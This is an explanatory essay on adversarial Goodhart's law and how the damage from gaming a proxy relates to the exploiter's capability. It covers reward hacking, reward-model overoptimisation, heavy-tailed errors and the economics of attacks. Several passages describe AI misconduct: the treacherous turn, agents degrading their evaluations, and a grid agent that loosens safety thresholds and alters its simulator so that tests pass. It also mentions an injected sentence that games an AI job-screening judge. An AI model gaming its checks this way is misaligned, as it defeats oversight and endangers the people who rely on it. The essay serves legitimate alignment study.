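# Adversarial Goodhart: does the damage from gaming a proxy grow with the capability of the exploiter?

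## What is adversarial Goodhart?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to guide decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the collapse by learning which measure a decision depends on and pushing that measure up to serve those goals.

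Suppose a company wants software that works. Its managers cannot easily see how much each programmer contributes, so they reward lines of code. A programmer who would rather be idle writes a script that generates thousands of lines that do nothing, and takes the afternoon off. This example comes from *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a 2017 post by Scott Garrabrant that he soon replaced with a better one. Working software is the goal, G. The line count is the proxy, M, the measurable stand-in on which the managers base their decisions. The company is the principal, which relies on the proxy and bears the loss when the proxy fails. The programmer is an exploiter, an agent who acts on the proxy for ends that are not the principal's. He is gaming the proxy, which means raising a score without a matching improvement in the goal. The company's loss is the damage. It can be much larger than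 the exploiter's gain, since a free afternoon may be worth little to the programmer but cause the company to miss a release.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* splits Goodhart's law into at least four mechanisms and illustrates each with basketball.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise alone. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, then selecting the highest M also selects for a large error, so G is lower than M suggests. Height helps a basketball player, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.

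Extremal Goodhart occurs when M takes values far outside the range in which anyone has observed its relation to G. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises M by some means other than raising G. Garrabrant's example reverses his others by making height the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.

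Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent. Scouts who choose by height give aspiring professionals a reason to lie about it.

Garrabrant called the regressional kind by far the most benign. A principal who faces only noise still does best by choosing the highest M, though the result is less good than it looked.

### An agent with a different goal

In the short version of Garrabrant's definition on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), optimising for a proxy gives adversaries an incentive to correlate their own goal with it, which destroys the proxy's correlation with the original goal. The model behind the definition has an agent A with its own goal, $G_A$. A and the principal depend on the same resources, so their goals are naturally opposed. If A knows that the principal chooses by M, A benefits from making the options with high M coincide with those that serve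 $G_A$, which cannot also be the options with high G. In the software company, the shared resource is the programmer's working day, and the script lets the programmer combine a high line count with an idle afternoon.

The exploiter only has to corrupt the top of the ranking, because the principal acts on nothing else. Suppose a firm tests 10,000 applicants and interviews the ten with the highest scores. Ten forged top scores would fill every slot, yet across all 10,000 applicants the test would predict ability almost as well as before. Garrabrant notes in both posts that an adversary can manipulate a few extreme cases more easily than all of them. A stricter principal, who interviews ten people instead of a thousand, therefore leaves the exploiter fewer scores to forge, provided the exploiter can reach the top at all.

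He also thought this was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and the mechanism behind the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop.

### Campbell's law, with numbers

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes the scheme. The principal, called the regulator, cannot act on the goal G directly. Instead, the regulator sets a threshold for the metric M and accepts every state of the world in which M reaches it. The paper then divides the adversarial cases by whether the regulator has offered the other agent an incentive.

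Where there is no incentive they speak of adversarial misalignment. The regulator may not know that the agent has goals of its own, or may not be wary enough of them. The agent does some selecting beforehand, knowing how the regulator will select later. It can steer towards extremes where M and G come apart, or make the noise worse, or interfere with whatever causes M. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the case closest to Campbell's law, which says that the more weight social decisions put on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Their model of it takes two lines:

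$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The subscript R marks the regulator and A the agent. X is whatever moves the regulator's metric without being part of the regulator's goal. The agent sees $M_R$ first and then chooses its own metric, $M_A$. Oddly, the product is as high when X is low and the agent dislikes the option as when X is high and the agent likes it.

A made-up case shows what the product is for. It adapts an example that a reader gave on the forum LessWrong, under the announcement *new paper expanding on the goodhart taxonomy*, in which a grant-maker wants applications and researchers who care only about theory write about applications they do not pursue. Suppose a department has twelve possible projects, one for every combination of three features. The project's true applied value $G_R$ is 0 or 2. The write-up undersells the project (X = −3), describes it fairly (X =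 0) or oversells it (X = +3). The department either wants to do the project ($G_A$ = +1) or does not ($G_A$ = −1). The funder sees only the sum $M_R$ and pays for every project that scores 2 or more.

If the department submits all twelve projects, six get funded, and the department wants three of those six. The funded projects have an average true value of 1.33, compared with 1 for all twelve, so the funder's metric selects better projects than average.

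Now the head of department filters the projects by $M_A$ before sending them in. Dropping the worst third removes the oversold projects that the department dislikes and the undersold ones that it likes. Half of the remaining projects are favourites, so the selection looks even-handed, but three of the four winners are favourites. If the head sends in only the best third, every winner is a favourite.

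| Projects submitted | Favourites among them | Projects funded | Favourites among them | Average true value of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The head's filter doesn't change the share of favourites in the pile. The funder's threshold raises that share by rejecting the undersold projects, which after the filter are all ones the department did not want. This is how weak selection by the agent (the head) hijacks the later selection by the regulator (the funder). Under the harsher filter, the funder's grants are worth 1 on average, no better than if they were awarded by lottery.

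In the middle row, the average value of a grant rises because the head has held back two oversold projects worth only 1 on average, but the total value the funder gets falls from 8 to 6. The agent has captured a good part of the selection before doing much harm. The equations treat the two goals as independent. If they included Garrabrant's shared resources, every favourite that won would reduce the value the funder gets.

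Manheim and Garrabrant also state that $G_A$ and $M_A$ are uncorrelated over the full set of states whenever X follows a normal distribution, but this is true only if X averages zero, as it does in the twelve projects. If X is independent of $G_A$, the covariance of $G_A$ and $M_A$ is the variance of $G_A$ times the average of X. If the department oversold its projects on average, the filter would favour its pet projects from the start, and an alert funder could see this bias in the pile.

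### Cobra effects

When the regulator does offer an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. In the formal version, the payment changes the agent's goal from $G_{A_0}$ to $G_{A_0} + M_R$. The agent now cares about the regulator's metric as well as its old goal, but it still has no stake in the regulator's goal.

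In the normal cobra effect, the agent finds another cause of the metric, Y, that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant, and increases it. In the cobra story, Y is breeding. The non-causal cobra effect starts from the same incentive, but the agent only selects hard among existing options, without changing the causes of the metric. This selection worsens the noise or drives the metric to an extreme. For example, hunters might breed no cobras but take them all from remote scrub, where the snakes are easy to find and bite nobody. The authorities would pay for many dead cobras and see no fewer bites in town.

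### Is it one kind of failure?

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, another LessWrong reader complained that Garrabrant did not define all four kinds of Goodhart in the same terms. Regressional and extremal Goodhart, and perhaps causal, are about distributions, while adversarial Goodhart is about agents. This difference makes it very hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that together they cover everything.

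The causal and adversarial categories do overlap. A draft prospect who lies about his height is interfering with the cause of a recorded number. A teacher who alters test scores is a causal case if the teacher relies on the scores, and an adversarial case if a school authority does. The reader had come to accept the mixture because Goodhart's law seems to defy any single formalism. The reader thought the adversarial category was worth having but extremely broad, and tried to divide it. One proposed subcategory was corrupted information, as when executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on reported earnings. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had acknowledged that the adversarial kind was less clear than the others. He added that failures among several agents are all fundamentally single-agent failures, set off by misaligned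 goals or poor coordination.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) handles the overlap with two lists. The first covers mechanisms, such as noise, extreme values and tampering with causes. The second separates naive Goodhart, where an honest attempt to optimise the proxy goes wrong, from adversarial Goodhart, where an agent deliberately exploits the proxy for a different goal. The lying prospect is then tampering on the first list and adversarial on the second, which seems the cleaner arrangement.

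### The claim about limits

If an adversary has only the ordinary mechanisms to work with, it is not obvious why the harm should be worse. One answer is that random error seldom produces an enormous gap between M and G, so a principal who picks from a random sample seldom encounters one, while an exploiter searches for such a gap or creates it. This answer leads easily to a broader claim that the statistics of the error limit how badly a proxy can fail unless there is an exploiter, in which case the only limit is the exploiter's capability. Capability here means how well the exploiter finds and carries out actions that achieve its ends, including the resources it commands. The claim can encourage optimism about AI, because it implies that ordinary mistakes in writing down a goal are survivable and that only exploiters are a worry.

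None of these writers directly claimed that the damage from gaming a proxy grows with the exploiter's capability; the argument combines separate remarks. Garrabrant wrote that noise is the benign case. He also wrote that keeping the proxy secret might work against ordinary adversaries but was unlikely to work against superintelligent ones, which is about defences, not the size of the loss. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, but they meant all four kinds, not the adversarial kind in particular.

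Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, came closest. They optimised language models against a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and fitted smooth curves to the results. Their experiment did not cover adversarial Goodhart, which they define as the model in training actively manipulating the proxy, because their models were not powerful enough to do this. They warned that the curves may break down once models are. But their results also cast doubt on the first half of the claim. The paper attributes most of the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart, and in the limit of optimisation its fitted curves give an unbounded loss without an adversary. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome without an adversary likewise depends on how heavy the tails of the error are, so the word "only" is the weakest part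 of the claim.

### Outside attackers and AI exploiters

Two classes of exploiter matter for AI, and their capability grows for different reasons. An outside attacker is separate from the AI system, such as a user, a spammer, or a data poisoner who plants material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Manheim's *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* lists such attacks, including feeding false reviews to a rating system and using decoys to teach a victim the wrong lesson. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes an older case without machine learning, in which electricity markets set prices by an optimisation with known criteria. A company that owns power lines or plants can time its maintenance to move those prices, as Enron did, legally. Enron's skill did not come from the pricing software,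 and better software would not have increased it. An outside attacker's capability can stay the same as AI improves, or it can grow if the attacker uses AI.

An AI exploiter is an AI system that exploits the proxy its developers use to train, score or supervise it. The usual result is reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend. The system finds loopholes with the same skill that makes it useful, so developers cannot easily make it more useful without also making it better at finding loopholes. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture that above some threshold of capability, an agent goes beyond gaming a fixed evaluation and starts spending effort on degrading the evaluation itself. They give a partial analysis but no full proof.

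An AI exploiter need not be hostile. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most recorded reward hacking has been benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. The agent pursues only the high score it was built to seek. It is arguably an adversary by Garrabrant's definition, since its goal differs from the principal's, but the 2024 scheme classes it as a naive optimiser. If that scheme is right, the catastrophe is one of the failures that statistics were supposed to limit.

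## Is an adversary the only cause of proxy failure that grows without limit?

A proxy failure can grow "without limit" in two senses. The loss may keep rising as the agent that optimises the proxy becomes more capable, or it may extend to everything the principal values. Either can happen without the other. An arsonist with one match can burn down a whole warehouse, and a more skilled one could do no more damage. An embezzler may take more every year as he learns the accounts, yet never come near emptying them. Some mathematical models set no minimum for the goal's value, so the loss can be infinite. For a real principal, an infinite loss means losing everything.

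The claim that statistics limit every kind of proxy failure except adversarial failure is most convincing when the proxy's error is ordinary noise.

### Normal noise

Let M = G + X, where X is noise, and let G and X be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a high reading on the proxy got there partly by being good and partly by luck. The variances determine the expected split:

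$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\, m$$

With equal variances, a reading of 4 implies an expected goal of 2, and a reading of 8 implies 4. The gap between reading and goal grows without limit, but the principal is better off with each higher reading. More noise only makes the expected goal rise more slowly. If the noise had three times the variance of the goal, a reading of 4 would still imply an expected goal of 1, against 0 for a random pick. Higher readings do take more effort to find. With equal variances, about one option in 430 reads 4 or more, and only about one in 130 million reads 8 or more.

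El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask instead whether M still ranks the options correctly within the top group the principal has already selected. With normally distributed noise, the correlation between M and G inside that group shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller, but extremely slowly. By their rule of thumb, if the noise has a tenth of the goal's standard deviation, M remains a useful guide until the principal is choosing about one option in $5 \times 10^{21}$.

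### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues tested a kind of proxy that developers use in practice. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

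They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that its answers tend to score higher. In both cases d measures how far the output has moved from that of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The starting model has a gold score R of 0, and the fitted curves are:

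$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain lasts until about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond those points, the answers are worse than the starting model's. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

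The unbounded loss in the previous section came from the fact that neither curve has a floor, but nobody measured such a loss. At n = 60,000 answers per question, d is about 3.2, and doubling d would take roughly $6 \times 10^{17}$ answers per question. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d because each training step starts from where the last one ended.

The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same d as one with 1.2 billion, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In this experiment the loss grew with the amount of optimisation, not with the size of the model being optimised, although two sizes are limited evidence. Larger proxy reward models, however, had smaller values of β and so were more robust to optimisation.

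The gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. If the error had been well-behaved noise, both would have kept rising, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in this case answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same sequence: a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate the score once the outputs no longer resemble the proxy's training data.

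Smooth behaviour seems robust as long as no model manipulates its proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the amount of preference data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A square-root-logarithmic formula fitted well across proxy sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues think manipulation could break the trend through abrupt phase changes. Their experiment also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want, because the gold model is right by definition.

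### Errors with thick tails

Huge errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but not under some others, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how much depends on this difference. The table compares a perfect option (G = 1) with a worthless one (G = 0). For three kinds of independent noise, it shows how many times more likely the perfect option is to clear a given threshold on M.

| Threshold on M | Normal noise (standard deviation 1) | Exponential noise (mean 1) | Power-law noise (density falls as $x^{-3.5}$) |
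|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Under normally distributed noise, a bad option almost never gets a very high reading, so a stricter threshold keeps improving the selection. Under exponential noise, the good option's advantage stays constant as the threshold rises, and the average goal value levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, meaning that more optimisation neither helps nor harms. Under power-law noise, a very high reading nearly always comes from one huge error, which a worthless option is almost as likely to have as a perfect one.

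The goal then falls as the principal selects harder. If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise follows the power law in the table, the options that clear a threshold of 1.1 have an average goal of 0.88. The average is 0.64 at a threshold of 2 and 0.52 at a threshold of 10, close to the 0.50 of a random pick. These averages hold for any such noise whose smallest error is below 0.1, so a more accurate proxy makes a reading of 10 rarer but no better as a guide to the goal.

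For proxies with this sort of error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on how selective a principal should be. An overall correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal does not justify choosing fewer than the top 14% of options. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The limit does not apply if the goal also follows a power law with a thicker tail than the noise, because selection then works better and better as it gets stricter. In one case they plotted, where the noise had the thicker tail, the harm began only at about one option in four million.

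The principal can lose the whole benefit of selecting. But as long as the noise is independent of the goal, the selected options are never worse on average than a random pick, however thick the tail, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a threshold.

The method of optimisation also matters. Suppose a language model produces an answer that the proxy overrates by 1,000,000 once in $10^{12}$ attempts. Training the model to give this answer once in 1,000 attempts raises its average proxy score by 1,000, but the other 999 answers are no better than before. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02, a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers, so the KL penalty that developers commonly use to limit training barely increases. Best-of-n sampling would need roughly $10^{12}$ attempts to find the same answer. For rewards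 whose tails thin out faster than any power law, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a slowly growing bound on the reward under best-of-n and concludes that the method avoids the severe failure that can occur under KL-penalised training.

### Errors that go with bad options

The floor can disappear when the distribution of the error depends on the quality of the option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal of the selected options falls to minus infinity. Every option's error has mean zero and the same variance, so a principal who checked only those two statistics at each level of quality would see no difference. But worse options have errors with thicker tails. The chance of a huge error x falls as $x^{-4}$ for the best options and as roughly $x^{-3}$ for terrible ones, so the very highest readings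 come mostly from terrible options. The result also requires a goal with no lowest value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with covariance c, and the goal varies more than the error does. For a high threshold m,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2c}\, m$$

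The goal keeps rising without limit, even though the correlation between M and G among the selected options goes to zero. This is called benign Goodhart. Dependence alone does no harm here because the numerator is the covariance of G and M. If a jointly normal proxy has positive covariance with the goal among ordinary options, selecting more extreme values of the proxy continues to raise the goal.

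In their other case the goal has an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The average goal of the selected options then falls towards 0, the lowest possible value, compared with 1 for a random pick. A thinner error tail makes it fall faster. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter if the density of the error falls as $x^{-3}$, and to a sixteenth if it falls as $x^{-5}$. In this single hand-built example the loss is total, which is the second sense of "without limit", and Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their settings include no malicious player.

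Such a dependence can arise without anyone arranging it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users slowly come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure was right except that it underestimated this habit. Across candidate algorithms, its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it and 986 on true satisfaction, while the best candidate got 56,539 on true satisfaction. They present this as a reason not to rule the danger out, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

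*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and calls the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions of human preference that the proxy leaves out. It also argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because the goal has no formula and so the tail of the error is unknown. The second argument seems stronger than the first. If the tail is unknown, we can't rule out the harmful regime, but that doesn't make it likely, and the theorems behind the argument cover only a few families of distributions.

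### A capable agent with a slightly wrong reward

In all these models, the principal or a training process picks from a distribution of options. Marklund and colleagues instead model an agent that plans using knowledge of its environment. The designer specifies a proxy reward for outcomes, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises it. True reward lies between −1 and 1, so the loss cannot be infinite, and "catastrophe" means performance below a threshold.

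The threshold for catastrophe lies somewhere between two reference values. The upper one is the value of a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The lower one is the value of pursuing an arbitrary target with full competence. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be worth close to nothing to the designer.

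Their main theorem concerns how much the designer must communicate to avoid it. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the proxy reward, $V^\dagger$ for the threshold, and $v$ for a number slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary target. Let p be the highest chance, for any single outcome, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. If performance stays at or above the threshold, then

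$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. The KL term on the right compares two biased coins, and it grows as safe outcomes become harder to single out. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach the outcome at the top of its list, or the ones just below it. If the agent can reach one outcome in a million, the designer must have got about a million entries right.

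How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, v = 0.01 and p of one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues have much worse cases in mind, such as a coding agent, for which an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them.

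The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a reward. They argue that clustering hardly helps, but they assume that an agent that can reach one outcome in a cluster can reach all of them. For a cluster as broad as "the lights stay on", the agent could probably reach some member in almost any environment, so the bound would shrink. Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never corrects it.

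Where these assumptions hold, the catastrophe can happen without hostile intent. In one of their examples, an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, leaving the grid exposed to a catastrophic blackout.

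Limiting the agent's capability avoids this. In the result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, the agent's objective includes a term that keeps it close to a harmless starting policy, and a parameter λ sets how hard it pushes on the proxy. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the best uninformed policy. The proof assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some uninformed policies are better than others. It shows that a good λ exists but not how to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* raises the same problem about the breaking point. The result resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

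Marklund and colleagues also compare the careless optimiser with an agent that maximises the negative of the true reward. The second agent typically does far more damage. In their setting, a careless optimiser can ruin the principal, but only an agent that aims for the worst outcome reliably reaches it.

### Where the categories run together

The grid agent makes it unclear what counts as an adversary. An agent that rewrites its own simulator is an adversary by Gao and colleagues' definition, although it is only optimising for a high score. If every optimiser strong enough to tamper with its proxy counts as an adversary, the claim that only adversaries cause proxy failure that grows without limit becomes true by definition, and it no longer supports optimism about ordinary mistakes in specifying a goal.

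An exploiter works through the other three mechanisms, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, so any limit on the proxy's error applies to exploiters too. If the proxy never misjudges an available option by more than δ, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2δ worse than the best one available, whether a random process, a strong optimiser or an enemy brought it to the top. An exploiter can do the principal more harm than that only by removing good options or adding ones that the proxy misjudges by more than δ.

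The four kinds also tend to appear in sequence as optimisation gets stronger. Regressional error appears at once, and causal mistakes when someone starts intervening. Extremal failures need options far outside the usual range. Adversarial failures come last, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and partly because only a powerful search finds scheming candidates. Given this order, the size of the loss could reflect the strength of the optimisation as much as the presence of an adversary. The order fits AI exploiters better than outside attackers, since a spammer can attack from the first day.

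### What survives of "only"

An adversary is not the only cause of unlimited proxy failure, in either sense. Without an adversary, the worst that can happen to the principal is that selection gains nothing, as long as the proxy's errors are independent of the goal. But if the proxy tends to overrate bad options, a strong enough optimiser can lose everything the principal values by pursuing only the proxy.

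An exploiter makes it easier to cause a large loss, because a single added option can be enough even when the noise is normal and independent, as in the first calculation. With 10,000 such options, the highest reading will be around 5.4, and the expected goal value of that option is about 2.7. If an exploiter adds one option that reads 8 but is really worth −10, the principal chooses it and ends up nearly 13 worse off.

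A cautious principal might rely on a guarantee that holds however the proxy's errors are distributed. If a proxy overestimates ordinary options by c on average, a random pick from the top 1% is overestimated by at most 100c on average, because at worst the whole overestimate sits in that 1%. But the guarantee covers only the options the principal checked, and the exploiter adds new ones afterwards. An optimiser with no other goal can find a disastrous option with a high proxy score if one exists, whereas an exploiter can create one, and how bad it is depends on what the exploiter has the ability and resources to build and disguise.

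## When does exploiting a proxy stop paying?

Building a bad option and disguising it as a good one takes skill, time and money. An exploiter who only wants profit won't do it unless the expected gains cover the expense. This suggests a limit on adversarial Goodhart that does not depend on the statistics of the proxy, because exploitation should stop where it is no longer profitable.

Security economists have studied this limit among online criminals, who mostly work by exploiting proxies. A bank cannot see who is at the keyboard, so it treats a correct password (M) as a sign that the customer wants the transfer (G). A thief with a stolen password satisfies M even though the customer doesn't want the transfer.

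### The break-even point

An exploit, in computer security, is a working method of turning a flaw in a system to the attacker's advantage. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the attacker's accounts as a single equation:

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per exploit}) \times (\text{number of victims}) - (\text{cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit})$$

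Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and brings in $0.50 per victim. The attacker breaks even at 100,000 victims. A program with 20,000 users is safe from this attacker however bad its security is, because robbing every one of them would lose $40,000. If development cost only $500, the break-even point would be 1,000 victims and the same program would be worth attacking.

The fixed cost explains why criminals concentrate on popular software. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. The fixed cost also explains why criminals treat all their victims alike. They use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and demand money for their return, which works on almost anyone who has files. Most computers probably hold something their owner would pay more to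 protect, but until recently a person had to look for it.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many of them ignore basic precautions. This is hard to explain if a user is only as safe as the weakest of those precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that when an attacker targets everyone at once, the return depends instead on the combined precautions of the whole population. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

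According to Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, an attack is profitable only if its average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds its cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with spam or a computer virus. Scalable attacks reach everybody, but they are conspicuous, so they attract defenders and rival criminals. Most types of attack are not scalable because each victim takes some individual effort, as with an email written for one recipient.

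An attacker who spends effort on each victim has to choose victims well, and profitable ones are rare. Let d be the share of people who would fall for the attack and yield a profit, and let T be the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker looks for outward signs of a good victim. If $t_p$ is the share of good victims who show the signs and $f_p$ the share of everyone else who shows them, then for small d the attack pays only if

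$$\frac{t_p}{f_p} \;\geq\; \frac{T}{d}$$

If one person in 10,000 is a good victim and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the signs have to be 500 times as common among good victims as among other people. Herley compares this with mammograms, where decades of work and millions of examples have produced a ratio of about 14.5. An attacker can usually reach a higher ratio by pursuing only the most obvious cases, but this misses most good victims. With Herley's example classifier, an attacker who needs a ratio of 10,000 attacks fewer than 1% of good victims.

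Rarity also ruins signs that used to work. A sign that identifies a good victim with 90% confidence when one person in 100 is suitable is right less than 1% of the time when one in 100,000 is. (Herley gives 0.09%, but his approximation fails at high probabilities, and the exact figure is about 0.9%.)

Even a successful break-in may earn little. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs accomplices, called money mules, who receive the money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Compromised computers in developed countries sold for about $100 to $180 per thousand, according to Herley. At $180 per thousand, an attacker would need to sell about 280,000 computers to recover $50,000 of development costs.

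This argument explains a good deal about ordinary crime, but it rests more on reasoning about costs and returns than on observation of criminals. Herley himself says the cost of choosing victims has hardly been studied.

### How much defence is worth buying

The principal has a break-even point too. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that would lose L in a breach and faces a probability v of suffering one if it spends nothing on security. Its expected loss is vL. Each dollar of security spending lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. In a simple case of their model, a firm that spends z has total expected costs of

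$$\frac{vL}{1+\alpha z} + z$$

where α measures how effective the spending is. The total is lowest when $1 + \alpha z = \sqrt{\alpha v L}$. If αvL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. Otherwise its best level of spending rises to at most a quarter of the expected loss, which it reaches when αvL = 4. A firm with an expected loss of $1 million would then spend $250,000 and accept the $500,000 of expected loss that remained. Across the two broad families of cases that Gordon and Loeb analysed, the ceiling is 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

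The ceiling depends on smoothly diminishing returns. If a single $900,000 repair would remove the whole $1 million loss and nothing cheaper would help, the firm should buy the repair. The model also treats v and α as constants, whereas a more skilled exploiter would probably raise v and might lower α. The ceiling also doesn't limit the damage, since half the loss in the example remains when a sensible principal stops adding protection.

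### Leaderboards, rankings and AI judges

The attack-value equation applies to proxies in AI once the gain and the cost are identified. Take a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the share of head-to-head votes they win. Suppose a chatbot has won half of its N honest votes and its seller wants to lift the share to 55% with k false votes. The seller needs

$$\frac{0.5N + k}{N + k} = 0.55, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{N}{9}$$

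With 9,000 honest votes, the seller needs 1,000 false ones. If automated accounts can cast them for 10 cents each, the scheme costs $100, and almost any gain in sales would justify it. If the leaderboard's checks raise the price to $5 a vote, the scheme costs $5,000. Twice as many honest votes would double the cost, so each honest voter helps protect the ranking a little, much as Florêncio and Herley describe for internet users.

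But the seller may not need to gain five points. If the next chatbot up is only half a point ahead, about 91 false votes are enough. A ranking therefore takes the fewest false votes to rig when the leading chatbots' scores are close, and buyers who look only at the top few places make those places the most valuable to win.

A seller who buys fake product reviews pays for each one and has to start again for each product, so the attack does not scale and is profitable mainly for products with high sales or wide margins.

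AI judges are different because many principals may use the same one. Suppose a hundred employers screen job applications with one language model, and someone finds a sentence that makes the model score any application highly. Finding the sentence takes work, but reusing it takes almost none, and it works at all hundred employers. An applicant who copies it from a public forum skips that work, so even a small chance of an interview makes copying worthwhile. Herley's remarks on scalable attacks suggest two limits. The trick becomes conspicuous as it spreads, so the model's developer can block it, and applicants who all use it gain no advantage over one another. The employers still lose, because their scores no longer separate good applicants from bad ones.

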